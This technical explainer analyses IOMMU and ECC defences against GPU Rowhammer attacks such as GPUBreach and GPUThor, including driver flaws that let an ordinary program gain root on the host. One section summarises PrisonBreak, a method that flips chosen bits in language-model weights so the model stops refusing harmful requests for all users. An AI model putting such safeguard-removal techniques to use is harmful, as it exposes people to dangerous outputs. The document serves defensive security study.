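2. Follow the link `/sys/bus/pci/devices/0000:65:00.0/iommu_group` to the numbered group. If there is no link, the IOMMU is not managing the card.
3. Read the file called `type` in that group.

Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs-kernel-iommu_groups* gives the meaning of the values, and describes `identity` as offering "zero protection".

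| Value of `type` | State | What a compromised GPU can reach in host memory |
|---|---|---|
| `identity` | Passthrough mode | Everything |
| `DMA-FQ` | Translated, deferred removal | Memory mapped for its group, plus some recently released pages |
| `DMA` | Translated, strict removal | Memory mapped for its group |

The group's `devices` directory shows what else shares the GPU's domain. Its `reserved_regions` file lists address ranges that get special treatment. The firmware specifies that those marked `direct` or `direct-relaxable` should stay available to a device at their physical addresses, so translation doesn't block the card's access to them. Running `lspci -vvv` as root shows whether ACS and ATS are on.

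Root can change a group's type by writing to the same file, but only after detaching the driver from the device. If the GPU is in use, it is usually easier to set `iommu.passthrough=0` and `iommu.strict=1` in the boot options, restart and read the file again.

These checks have to be run on the host. Inside a rented virtual machine, the same files show at most a virtual IOMMU that the provider exposes, so a cloud customer can't use them to verify the provider's settings.

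### Checking the setting on Windows

Windows makes it easy to check the machine's DMA protection but hard to check the graphics card's. System Information (`msinfo32.exe`) lists the machine's setting as "Kernel DMA Protection" on its summary page, and Windows Security lists it as "Memory access protection" under "Core isolation details". If the protection is off and System Information also shows that virtualization is disabled in the firmware, Microsoft advises enabling virtualization in the firmware settings. This won't help on every machine, since Microsoft's *Policy CSP* states that the computer must have supported the feature when it was made.

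A reading of "On" does not show whether DMA remapping is active for the GPU. For most devices, an administrator can check "DMA remapping policy" on the Details tab in Device Manager. According to Microsoft's *DEVPKEY_Device_DmaRemappingPolicy*, 2 means that the device's drivers can use remapping, 1 means that at least one has opted out, and 0 means that the driver's setup file doesn't specify. A value of 2 does not confirm that the IOMMU is remapping the device's memory accesses. Microsoft's *Enabling DMA remapping for device drivers* also warns that the mechanism for opting drivers in or out doesn't support graphics drivers.

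Windows manages IOMMU isolation for GPUs through its graphics kernel, Dxgkrnl. Microsoft's *IOMMU-based GPU isolation* describes this feature, which arrived with Windows 10 version 1803. It was on by default only on PCs using Application Guard, which ran the Edge browser in an isolated container. Even on those PCs, Windows attached the GPU to its IOMMU domain only once it created the first secure virtual machine, so until then the feature did not restrict the GPU's memory access.

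Developers can force the feature on through the registry, but the flag that attaches the GPU to its domain works only together with one that maps all physical memory into that domain. The IOMMU then translates the GPU's requests but doesn't block its access to any physical memory.

Windows 11 version 22H2 added a newer remapping system, partly for GPUs that can't address all the memory in a large machine. Microsoft's *IOMMU DMA remapping* explains that Dxgkrnl compares the highest address the GPU can use with the installed memory at startup. If a GPU can address only 1 TB and the machine has more, Windows uses the IOMMU to map addresses below 1 TB to memory anywhere in the machine. The same card doesn't need this on a workstation with 128 GB. Drivers for separate graphics cards must support remapping to be certified for this version, but Windows still chooses between remapping, passthrough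 and other modes.

So none of these Windows checks shows that the IOMMU is restricting a particular GPU's memory access. Without confirmation from the card's or system's vendor, it is safer to assume that a compromised GPU on a Windows machine can reach all host memory, even if Kernel DMA Protection is on.

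## Why the IOMMU is often off by default

Andrew Kwong, who co-wrote GDDRHammer, has said that firmware leaves the IOMMU off for compatibility and speed. Both reasons are real, but firmware is only one cause. The operating system has its own default, and on servers with several GPUs an administrator may turn off translation because NVIDIA's setup guides recommend it.

### Firmware defaults

On some Intel machines, the owner has to enable the IOMMU in both the firmware and the kernel. *Thunderhammer* (2025) caused bit flips in host memory from devices attached over PCI Express and Thunderbolt. Repeating the test with the IOMMU on involved enabling VT-d in the firmware and then adding `intel_iommu=on` to the Linux boot options. Tom's Hardware suggested enabling the IOMMU in the BIOS (the firmware settings) as a defence against the April 2026 attacks. If the kernel leaves Intel's IOMMU driver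 off, the owner also has to turn on the driver.

Kwong's explanation may well fit the machine his own team attacked. That team, Hu and colleagues, used an AMD EPYC server processor and Ubuntu 24.04.3. Linux starts AMD's IOMMU driver unless someone disables it, and AMD describes the IOMMU as on by default in Linux. Yet Lin and colleagues report in the GPUThor paper that the IOMMU was off in that attack. The kernel's default can't explain this, so either the firmware had it off or someone had turned it off by hand.

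On another AMD machine, the default "Auto" setting probably turned the IOMMU on. In *CUDA P2P crash with threadripper*, a thread on the NVIDIA Developer Forums, a user reported that direct transfers between GPUs froze the machine when the board's IOMMU setting was "Auto" or "Enabled" but worked when it was "Disabled". Kwong's claim is therefore true of some boards but isn't a general rule, and owners can't assume that "Auto" means either on or off.

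PCs that come with Microsoft's Kernel DMA Protection are another exception, because their firmware must use the IOMMU before Windows starts. A workstation assembled from parts may not have this protection.

### Linux defaults

Lin and colleagues write in the GPUThor paper that the IOMMU is commonly disabled on Ubuntu, citing Thunderclap (2019) and GeForge. This is true of older Ubuntu systems on Intel processors, but Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has since changed the default.

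By about version 5.15, the Linux kernel's developers had turned on Intel's IOMMU by default. Righi, an engineer at Canonical, proposed in *Enable CONFIG_INTEL_IOMMU_DEFAULT_ON and CONFIG_INTEL_IOMMU_SCALABLE_MODE_DEFAULT_ON* that Ubuntu do the same. He warned that some old machines, especially those with buggy firmware, might no longer start.

| Date | Intel's IOMMU in Ubuntu's standard kernel | Reason |
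|---|---|---|
| April 2022, release of Ubuntu 22.04 | On | To match the kernel developers' default |
| May 2022, update to 22.04 | Off | Graphics problems and possible boot failures |
| February 2024, for Ubuntu 24.04 | On | Most of the problems had probably gone |

The first attempt to turn the IOMMU on by default ended about two weeks after the release. Righi (2022), in *[SRU][J][PATCH 1/1] Revert "UBUNTU* turned the option off again after users reported display faults, even though the kernel developers were keeping it on. He noted that the IOMMU could also stop machines from booting.

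Two years later, Righi (2024), in *[U/N][PATCH 1/1] UBUNTU* reversed that decision. He reasoned that most of the faults had probably been fixed by then, or that owners had retired the old hardware. He also cited a case suggesting that leaving the IOMMU off could cause problems with modern hardware and drivers.

On an Intel machine with a standard Ubuntu 24.04 kernel, the IOMMU should therefore be on if the firmware allows it. With the original 22.04 kernel, the administrator has to add the boot parameter `intel_iommu=on`. This should also turn on translation, because that kernel's build settings don't make passthrough the default on PCs. These changes didn't affect AMD machines, because the build option controls only Intel's driver.

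Other Linux distributors faced the same decision in May 2022. A week after Righi turned the option off, Ko (2022), in *[PATCH 2/2][SRU][OEM-5.14/OEM-5.17] UBUTNU*, proposed turning it on in the Ubuntu kernels that PC makers install on their own models. PC makers can test the exact hardware they sell, but a general Ubuntu kernel has to start on almost any machine.

In the same month, Proxmox's *[PATCH pve-kernel] d/rules* (2022) proposed turning the IOMMU off in Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines. Another option discussed was to document the problem and ask owners of affected hardware to change the setting themselves. That would keep the protection for everyone else, but an owner whose machine won't start may have trouble finding the release notes.

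### Devices and drivers that break

The IOMMU blocks any DMA that the kernel hasn't approved, whether it comes from an attacker or a badly written driver. If a driver gives a device a buffer's physical address without first having the kernel map the buffer for that device, the transfer still works while the IOMMU is off, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years. Once translation is turned on, the device's first access to the buffer faults.

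A laptop camera failed in much this way when Ubuntu first turned on Intel's IOMMU. The log in *intel_iommu breaks Intel IPU6 camera*, a report on Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad, records the camera's processor trying to read from an address at about 4.4 GB, in a page whose IOMMU entry didn't permit reading. Until Ubuntu released a fix, the camera's owners had to choose between a working camera and the IOMMU's protection.

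Firmware bugs can cause similar failures. Some firmware makes a USB keyboard look like an older PS/2 keyboard so that it works before the operating system loads its own driver. This requires the USB hardware to use memory that the firmware has set aside. *Linux IOMMU Support*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that firmware reports such regions to the operating system in a special structure. If the firmware maker leaves a region out, the device loses access to it when the IOMMU starts translating addresses, which can break a machine that worked with the IOMMU off.

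Displays have caused Ubuntu the most trouble with the IOMMU. According to Launchpad's *Allow configuring kernel with iommu=igfx_off by default*, many GPU bugs appeared every time Ubuntu's developers tried to turn the IOMMU on by default, but users expected their screens to work without any changes. It proposed leaving the IOMMU on but exempting integrated graphics, which are built into the processor.

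Exempting integrated graphics from the IOMMU would weaken protection against the published Rowhammer attacks very little. Those attacks flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of separate graphics cards, which would remain behind the IOMMU, whereas integrated graphics normally use the host's own memory. The exemption leaves one device with free access to the host, but it gives up much less protection than turning the IOMMU off for the whole machine.

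### What translation costs

Translation takes time in two ways. The kernel has to add and remove page-table entries as drivers set up and release buffers, and the IOMMU can need four reads of host memory to look up a translation that isn't in its cache.

The IOMMU's performance overhead depends heavily on how a program moves its data. A 10 GB copy from host memory to the GPU covers about 2.6 million pages if the IOMMU maps the data in 4 KB pages, but 5,120 if it uses 2 MB pages. The larger pages therefore require far fewer lookups. If the program reuses one buffer for its transfers, the kernel has to map that buffer only once.

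The IOMMU tends to slow network cards more because they handle many small packets, often in separate buffers. This helps explain why Intel's tuning guide for network cards recommends passthrough mode. That recommendation is weak evidence about a GPU that loads a model once and then works mostly from its own memory, since the IOMMU doesn't translate accesses that stay on the card. The slowdown for this kind of work on a single GPU is probably small, but it could be much larger for a program that constantly fetches small pieces of data from the host.

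Users have reported serious slowdowns in transfers between GPUs. In the NVIDIA Developer Forums post *Peer-to-peer DMA transfers bug under Intel Vt-d IOMMU virtualization*, a user with four GTX 1080 Ti cards got poor results in NVIDIA's bandwidth test until they set `iommu=soft`, which can also remove the IOMMU's protection. The machine ran Linux 4.15, from 2018, on a board with the X399 chipset. The post doesn't give the size of the slowdown, and one old machine is weak evidence about current ones.

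### Direct transfers between devices

Large AI jobs often spread a model over several GPUs, which must constantly exchange results. Writing directly from one card into another's memory is faster than copying the data through the host. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA extends this to other devices, so a network card, for example, can put incoming data directly into GPU memory.

For these transfers, a GPU exposes part of its memory at a range of physical addresses. Suppose that range starts at 256 GB and a network card sends a write to that address. In passthrough mode, the write reaches the GPU. With translation on, the IOMMU treats 256 GB as an IOVA and looks it up in the network card's page tables. If the kernel hasn't created a matching entry, the write faults.

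NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* requires administrators to disable the IOMMU or put it in passthrough mode. This requirement seems to come from how the software developed rather than from a limit of IOMMUs. The kernel could map the GPU's address range for the network card, and since CUDA 8.0 NVIDIA has provided driver functions meant mainly for machines where a device's addresses differ from physical ones. But NVIDIA still lists IOMMU address translation as incompatible, and administrators are limited to what the vendor supports.

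Access Control Services (ACS) causes a separate problem, because it sends traffic between devices on a longer route. NVIDIA ranks the possible routes between a GPU and another device:

| Route | Performance according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Through PCI Express switches only | Best |
| Through one processor | Works, but slower; reads are very slow on some processors |
| From one processor to another | Can be extremely slow or unreliable |

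Some operators turn ACS off because it moves traffic from the first route to the second. In a 2017 discussion on the vfio-users mailing list, *Linux iommu issue with peer-to-peer dma transfers between NVidia GTX 1080s*, one participant explained how to disable ACS on each PCI Express bridge between the cards.

Another participant in the vfio-users discussion reported that a Quadro K4000, a workstation card, failed the same test with the IOMMU on. This casts doubt on some users' suspicion that NVIDIA had left the fault in its consumer cards to sell more expensive ones. Passthrough mode, NVIDIA's usual workaround, hadn't solved the problem for the GTX 1080 cards, so it may not be enough on some machines.

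### NVIDIA's and AMD's advice

GPUBreach (Lin et al.) states that all major vendors, including NVIDIA and AMD, recommend enabling the IOMMU. NVIDIA does recommend this in its security advice, but following its performance advice removes the protection.

| NVIDIA's guidance for | Recommended IOMMU setting | Host memory a hijacked GPU can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with several GPUs | Passthrough, if the IOMMU is on | All of it |
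| GPUDirect RDMA | Off or passthrough | All of it |
| Defence against GPUThor | On, with DMA isolation verified | Only what the kernel has mapped for its group |

The first row comes from NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems*, which covers its Triton software for running trained AI models. NVIDIA doesn't support direct copies between GPUs over PCI Express when Linux runs directly on the hardware with the IOMMU enabled, and recommends `iommu=pt` for the best performance. Under its instructions, the administrator first checks the kernel log. If the log shows no IOMMU, the administrator needs to do nothing more for speed, although this is the least secure of the possible results.

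An administrator who follows the performance guide and then reads the later security notice could easily believe that the server complies with both, because the IOMMU is on. They would have to check the GPU's IOMMU group type in Linux to discover the conflict.

NVIDIA's security advice has also varied. When Hu and colleagues reported GDDRHammer, NVIDIA suggested making sure ECC was on. For GPUThor, which defeated ECC, NVIDIA advised owners to use both ECC and the IOMMU. According to OSG, NVIDIA's position is that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to control of the host. A server that relies on direct transfers may lose them by enabling the IOMMU.

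The conflict is smaller on servers with AMD's Instinct accelerators, because address translation on the host doesn't interfere with their XGMI links. Network cards that exchange data directly with the accelerators still use PCI Express, and AMD warns that the platform may limit those transfers.

AMD also says the IOMMU can help direct transfers, for example when a device can't address all of the machine's memory, and that it handles interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a processor to respond, on machines with many processor cores. A large server may therefore need the IOMMU running even if its operator doesn't want translation. On such a server, passthrough mode is a more likely weakness than a disabled IOMMU.

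### Who bears the cost

A board maker that turns the IOMMU on by default gets complaints from customers whose machines no longer start or whose displays fail. Leaving it off avoids those complaints, and any attack harms the owner rather than the board maker. Linux distributors have a similar incentive, as Ubuntu's quick reversal in 2022 shows. Users notice the failures immediately and can easily blame the new default, but almost nobody will trace a stolen password back to a firmware setting.

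Leaving the IOMMU off is usually a poor choice on a workstation with one graphics card. The strongest performance argument for disabling it doesn't apply, because there is no second GPU to exchange data with, and an ordinary program could still use the card to take over the machine. Old hardware is a good reason to test the setting before relying on it, but not to leave the protection off on a new workstation.

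For cloud operators, the drawbacks of enabling the IOMMU depend on how they rent out GPUs. An operator that assigns a whole card to a virtual machine already needs the IOMMU to keep the card within that machine's memory. One that runs customers' containers directly on the host can choose passthrough mode for faster transfers between cards, but an attacker who takes over the host can reach every customer on it.

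The IOMMU setting can still make a difference when ECC is on. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, Lin and colleagues found 27 errors suitable for an attack. ECC detected 26 of them but couldn't repair them, and it missed the other one. With the IOMMU off, they could use either kind of error to gain root on the host. With it on, they could still do so with the missed error, but the detected errors left them only about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped their program, which made the GPUBreach method hard to apply.

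The case for enabling translation by default is therefore strong on recent single-GPU machines, and Ubuntu 24.04 has moved in that direction. On a multi-GPU server, forcing translation on could break the transfers the owner bought the machine for, so the operator has a reason to use passthrough mode. An operator who does so should assume that anyone who can run code on the GPUs may be able to take over the host.

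Some servers can use different IOMMU modes for different devices. If an administrator chose passthrough mode only to speed up a network card, and the GPU doesn't exchange data directly with other devices, Linux can leave the network card in passthrough mode and translate the GPU's addresses. This works only if the two are in separate IOMMU groups. This setup keeps the faster networking without giving a hijacked GPU access to all of the host's memory.

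## What an enabled IOMMU does not protect

Even when the IOMMU translates every request from the graphics card, it does not protect the GPU's own memory or the host memory that the card shares with its driver. GPUBreach (Lin et al., University of Toronto, April 2026) exploited both on an RTX A6000 with ECC off.

### Other users' data on the card

On a shared card, a program that controls its own GPU page table can access other users' data and running code. It can then return what it finds to the host as if it were an ordinary result, using DMA that the IOMMU allows.

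#### Private keys

Lin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could steal encryption keys from a program using cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The victim program ran the library's example key exchange, in which two parties agree on a shared secret. The private key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each time, and the attacking program had to copy the right page in that time. It recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges.

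A 4.4% success rate per exchange is significant on a busy server because the attacker gets many attempts. If each exchange gives the attacker an independent 4.4% chance, the probability of at least one success in *n* exchanges is 1 − 0.956ⁿ, which passes 50% after 16 exchanges and 95% after 67.

The value of a stolen key depends on how long the software uses it. If a service creates a new key for every conversation, a stolen key lets an attacker read only one conversation. A key reused for months would be worth far more, and would probably also spend more time in GPU memory.

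#### Model weights

An AI model's weights are an easier target because they stay in GPU memory while the model is running. Lin and colleagues read them from an inference server. The models they tested had about 16 GB of weights, which took about a minute and a half to copy in full.

The team then compared simple statistics of the stolen weights, such as the average for each layer, with those of known models. This took about 15 minutes and showed whether the model came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma family, even after fine-tuning.

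These were all public models, and the team didn't try to rebuild a working model from the copy. That gives a company with a private model little reassurance, because the attacker would already have the weights and would only have to work out how they fit together.

#### A maths library

GPU memory also holds program code. Lin and colleagues altered cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while the machine-learning framework PyTorch was using it to run image-recognition models. They disabled a single branch instruction, which determines what part of the code runs next. All five models they tested became useless:

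| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.12% | +1.3% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.10% | −4.3% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.10% | −6.6% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.10% | −2.9% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.10% | −6.6% |

The models sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is about what random guessing would achieve.

The attacker needs to know which instruction to change. The library had 5,436 candidates, and 1,000 random attempts over 24 hours found none that ruined every model. A systematic search found one in under two hours. An attacker can run that search in advance on another machine with the same software versions.

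Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthier than corrupting a model's weights. An operator who checks the weights will find them intact, and users can't inspect the code in GPU memory. But the classifier is wrong 999 times in 1,000, so anyone who looks at its answers will quickly notice a problem, although they may spend a long time looking for the cause in the wrong place.

The key theft and model sabotage experiments are useful to an operator who shares a GPU between customers, because they show what those customers could lose even when the IOMMU is working correctly. The paper's reviewers considered both attacks "not particularly impactful", because an attacker who can read and write all GPU memory can obviously carry them out. They are right that neither attack adds a new capability.

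### Bit flips that undo a language model's refusals

An attacker can also damage a model without controlling any page table, by flipping bits in the weights themselves. GPUHammer did this to ruin a model's accuracy. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, December 2024) used a few carefully chosen flips to make language models stop refusing harmful requests. Its current version includes a test on a real GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory and ECC off.

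A few bits can have this much effect because of how computers store the weights. Language models often use 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the remaining digits. Coalson and colleagues give the example of a weight of about −0.109, stored as −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Flipping one of the digit bits might change it to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.117, a negligible change. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168.

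The paper reports two sets of results, and the higher figures don't come from real Rowhammer attacks:

| | Any bit available | Real bit flips on an RTX A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 10 | 5 |
| Weights changed per model | 5 to 25 | 19 to 25 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 80–98% | 69–91% |

On the A6000, the team hammered eight banks and found only ten bits that would flip. They needed just two of those physical locations, which they reused for different weights. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points, so an operator who monitored only the quality of normal answers might not notice.

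PrisonBreak's bit flips affect everyone who uses that copy of the model. An ordinary jailbreak prompt gets around refusals only in the user's own conversation. After the bit flips, the model answers harmful requests without a jailbreak prompt, and it keeps doing so until the operator reloads it.

The attack works only if the attacker shares the GPU with the model and the platform moves idle jobs out of GPU memory to make room for others. The attacker must also know the weights of the model or of a closely related one. When Coalson and colleagues chose which bits to flip using an earlier training stage of the same model, 70% of harmful requests still succeeded. With a more distantly related model, between 16% and 20% succeeded.

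The five models attacked on the A6000 were open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models, which run across many cards.

Limiting the size of weights offers only partial protection. In tests on three models, it reduced the attack's average success rate from 87% to 10%, but the rate rose to 70% when the attacker chose which bits to flip with the limits in mind. ECC is the relevant setting against this attack, not the IOMMU, because the bits flip in GPU memory.

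### Host memory that the driver shares with the card

The GPU and its driver exchange messages through buffers in host memory. The card uses these buffers to reply to the driver's commands, report page faults and signal that it has finished a task. Normally, only privileged parts of the card write these messages, such as the GPU's MMU and the GPU System Processor, a small processor that runs NVIDIA's firmware. Ordinary GPU programs can't write to the buffers because the driver gives them no page-table entries for that memory.

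A program that controls its GPU page table can create such an entry itself. The IOMMU lets the program's writes through because the kernel has given the card access to those buffers. The IOMMU can't tell a forged message from a genuine one, since the requester ID doesn't show which program or processor on the card sent the request.

NVIDIA's driver didn't catch the forged messages either. Lin and colleagues read its code and found dozens of places where it used values from these buffers without checking them, including message lengths, loop counts and list indexes. A few did have checks, but only in debugging code that NVIDIA leaves out of the released driver.

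#### How an unchecked value defeats the IOMMU

Suppose a driver has a 4 KB buffer for messages, and a message arrives with a header that gives its length as 5 KB. If the driver checks that length against the size of the buffer, it can reject the message. If it uses the length without checking, it copies all 5 KB, and the last 1 KB overwrites whatever the kernel has stored next to the buffer.

The IOMMU would have stopped the GPU from writing to that kernel data directly, but here the driver writes to it. The driver runs on the CPU, whose memory accesses the IOMMU doesn't check. The GPU needs access only to the buffer containing the false length.

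GPUBreach exploited an error of this kind. Lin and colleagues overwrote data that the driver relied on, which let them make the driver write to kernel memory at an address they chose. They used this to change the kernel's record of their program's user rights and gained a root shell. The Hacker News (2026) quotes their summary, which calls the buffers "trusted driver state".

The attacker also has to find the kernel's data in memory, because Linux randomizes its addresses each time it starts. Lin and colleagues assumed that an attacker could find these addresses with other published techniques. A defender might block this step, but it would be unwise to rely on that, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to recover the addresses.

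#### Signs of the attack

An administrator who watches the kernel log for DMA faults probably won't detect this attack. The card accesses only memory it is allowed to use, so the IOMMU logs no fault.

The attack leaves another trace because it corrupts the messages between the GPU and the driver. The card then stops working until someone resets it, while the rest of the machine keeps running. An unexplained GPU failure on a shared machine is therefore worth investigating, although GPUs also fail for many reasons other than attacks, and an attacker would already have root by the time the card stopped.

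### Drivers and cards tested

Lin and colleagues report that the attack on the host worked on a range of NVIDIA driver versions, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. These versions span about two years, so the problem wasn't a mistake in one update.

The flaws are in host software, so they shouldn't depend on the GPU model. To check this, the team repeated the attack on two more cards, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, which is a server card from the newer Ada generation. Neither card produced real bit flips, so the team simulated them by making the change a flip would have made and then continuing the attack as usual.

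The simulations show that the second half of the attack works on these cards. An attacker who corrupts their page tables, whether by Rowhammer or another flaw, can get into the kernel even with the IOMMU enabled. But the simulations don't show that anyone can corrupt the page tables. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues later tried their much stronger hammering on the same two models, using 1 GB of memory on each, and found no bit flips.

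These two cards currently resist the attack because of their memory, not the driver or the IOMMU. That protection could disappear if researchers find a better way to hammer the memory, as happened with the A6000. The reviewers of GPUBreach noted that its complete attack, starting from real bit flips, worked on only one GPU.

GPUBreach also relies on Unified Virtual Memory, an NVIDIA feature that automatically moves data between host and GPU memory as programs need it. All NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation support it, and most shared systems offer it. The attack doesn't work on some virtual GPU setups because they turn the feature off. The paper's text is clear about this, although a summary table appears to have the two entries for the feature reversed.

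The attack also works when several programs run on the GPU at once through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. Lin and colleagues list its effect as unknown on GPUs that use hardware partitions or confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the machine's operator.

### Thunderclap

Thunderclap, published by Markettos and colleagues in 2019, showed before GPUBreach that a device could take over a host through memory the IOMMU allows it to use. The attack used a purpose-built malicious device, which Lin and colleagues describe as based on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. Once attached to a computer, the device exploited weaknesses in the operating system through DMA and gained higher privileges while the IOMMU was on.

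Both attacks work because software on the host shares memory with a device and is written on the assumption that the device will behave as its maker intended. The IOMMU controls which memory the device can reach, but not whether the data the device writes there is safe to use.

The difference is in what the attacker needs:

| | Thunderclap | GPUBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile device | Custom hardware | The machine's own graphics card |
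| How the attacker gains control of it | By building it | By flipping bits from an ordinary program |
| Physical access | Needed to attach the device | Not needed |
| IOMMU | On | On |

GPUBreach shows that an ordinary program can make a genuine graphics card send hostile data, so driver developers can no longer reasonably rule out an internal card as an attacker. Doing so was reasonable before, because the card ran the vendor's firmware, and someone who could replace it could probably do worse things to the machine. Developers of drivers for external devices already had more reason to distrust the hardware.

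Other drivers have this problem too. Lin and colleagues also cite DMARacer, a 2025 study that looked for timing errors in how drivers handle DMA. Some drivers check a value in shared memory and then read it again before using it, so a malicious device can change the value after it passes the check.

### What the IOMMU still achieves

Relying on the IOMMU is safe only if the GPU can do no harm through the memory it is allowed to access. With the NVIDIA drivers that Lin and colleagues tested, it can do harm. An unprivileged program can take over the whole machine even if the administrator has turned on the IOMMU, confirmed that it translates the GPU's addresses and chosen strict mode.

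An enabled IOMMU doesn't stop every attack, but it still limits what a hijacked GPU can do. With the IOMMU off, the GPU can change any kernel data directly. The attacker doesn't need a software bug, so no driver update can prevent this. With the IOMMU on, the attacker has to find a flaw in how the driver handles the shared buffers, and the driver's developers can fix such flaws.

The driver contains dozens of unchecked values, so fixing only the one that GPUBreach used would leave an attacker others to try. But Lin and colleagues didn't turn every one of them into a full takeover, and some may allow nothing worse than a crash.

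The phrase "one driver" also applies only if the card has an IOMMU group to itself. If the card shares its group with a network card, for example, the attacker could also try to exploit any unchecked value in the network card's driver.

On a shared GPU, a hijacked card could probably also read or change data that other users' programs have shared with it, such as input waiting for processing, without exploiting the driver. The kernel keeps one set of IOMMU tables for the whole card, not one for each program, so the IOMMU lets the card access all of that data. The GPUBreach experiments didn't test this attack, but it follows from how the IOMMU identifies devices.

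The IOMMU protects a cloud provider better if the provider assigns the whole card to one customer's virtual machine. The GPU driver then runs inside that virtual machine, so an attack on the driver should give the attacker root there but not on the provider's host. This is inferred from the design, not tested, because Lin and colleagues focused on cards connected directly to the host. The arrangement doesn't protect the customer, whose data and programs are inside the virtual machine.

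### Whether NVIDIA has fixed the driver

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have announced a fix for the flaws that GPUBreach used. When Lin and colleagues reported the attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. That notice gives advice on settings, so updating it would not change the driver.

As of late August 2026, NVIDIA's public list of people who have reported security flaws credited none of GPUBreach's seven authors with a flaw given an official number in 2026. This suggests that no fix was public by then but doesn't prove it, because NVIDIA could have corrected the code without announcing it or credited someone else who found the same problem.

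NVIDIA has released newer drivers than those Lin and colleagues tested. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists version 580.159.03 and the 595 series, both later than 580.95.05, but it covers a different flaw, in which the driver uses memory after releasing it. A machine with every security update installed could therefore still be vulnerable to GPUBreach.

GPUBreach's attack on the host still worked in the GPUThor experiments, which Lin and colleagues reported to NVIDIA five months after GPUBreach. But their test machine may not have had the latest driver.

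Developers of Nova, a separate Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs written in Rust, have begun adding checks of this kind. In June 2026, Courbot (2026) reviewed a patch that makes Nova discard oversized messages from one of the card's processors. Until then, Nova had tried to set aside memory for a message of any size. The following month, Courbot accepted another patch, which catches invalid positions in a message queue. These changes don't protect machines that run the driver GPUBreach attacked.

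Even a complete fix to how NVIDIA's driver reads its messages would close only the route to the host. Bits could still flip in GPU memory, and an attacker could still steal keys or alter models there. OSG warned its sites in August 2026 that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because the fault is in the hardware. Until NVIDIA confirms a fix, it is safest to assume that a program able to corrupt the GPU page table can also gain root on the host, even with the IOMMU on.

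## What ECC on a GPU corrects, detects and costs

ECC acts on the flipped bit before any request reaches the IOMMU. If ECC repairs a page-table entry before the GPU uses it, the attacker gains no control of the page table. How well this works depends mainly on how many bits flip close together.

GPU ECC generally uses SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting) codes. With a few check bits for each block of data, the hardware can correct any single flipped bit in the block and report any two, but three or more may go undetected.

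### A SECDED code worked by hand

Richard Hamming described this family of codes in 1950. A small one uses 8 bits to store 4 bits of data. Number the positions 1 to 8, with the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in the other four. The hardware sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
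- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- The whole block: all eight positions

For the data 1011, the stored block is 01100110. When the hardware reads the block, it counts the 1s in each group again. If one bit has flipped, the numbers of the groups with an odd count add up to its position. Position 6, for example, belongs to groups 2 and 4. The count for the whole block shows whether the number of flips is odd or even.

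| Flipped positions | Block as read | Groups now odd | Whole block | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | Delivers 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back and delivers 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Odd | Flips position 2 and delivers 0000 |

In the last case, three flips produce the same counts as a single flip at position 2, so the hardware changes a fourth bit, which was correct. This case is the dangerous one because the program receives 0000 instead of 1011 while the error log shows a successful repair.

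A detected uncorrectable error (DUE) is an error that ECC reports but cannot correct. Silent data corruption (SDC) is wrong data that ECC does not report.

The limits follow from the code's minimum distance, which is the smallest number of positions in which two valid blocks differ. A code with minimum distance *d* can correct up to *t* flips and detect up to *s* flips (where *s* is at least *t*) if *d* ≥ *t* + *s* + 1. This code has *d* = 4, so it can correct one flip and detect two. It could detect three if the hardware never corrected any, but then even one flip would stop a program.

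In the 8-bit code, the hardware wrongly treats every triple flip as a single flip. Larger codes often leave some combinations of check results unused, so they happen to detect some triple flips.

### System-level ECC, on-die ECC and no ECC

System-level ECC, which NVIDIA calls SYS-ECC, runs in the GPU's memory controller. The controller adds check bits when it writes data and tests them when it reads the data back. A card can also have on-die ECC, which runs inside the memory chip and corrects errors before the chip sends the data to the controller.

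| | System-level ECC | On-die ECC | No ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | RTX A6000, many data-center cards | A100, H100, RTX 5090 | Most consumer cards with GDDR6 |
| Default | Off on the RTX A6000, on for NVIDIA's data-center line | Always on | None |
| Can the owner switch it? | On many cards | No | No |
| Does the owner see error counts? | Yes | Often not for repaired errors | No |

In an older note, NVIDIA states that ECC is on by default for all its Tesla boards, its name at the time for the data-center line. Owners could turn it off, but NVIDIA strongly advised against this. AMD also offers an ECC feature for GDDR6.

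Buyers can't always tell from the product name whether a card has system-level ECC. In the forum thread *Modern list of ECC enabled Quadro and Tesla cards*, a user found that NVIDIA's P5000 and P6000 supported it but the P5200 did not. Another participant knew of no complete list from NVIDIA. Querying the card itself is the dependable way to check.

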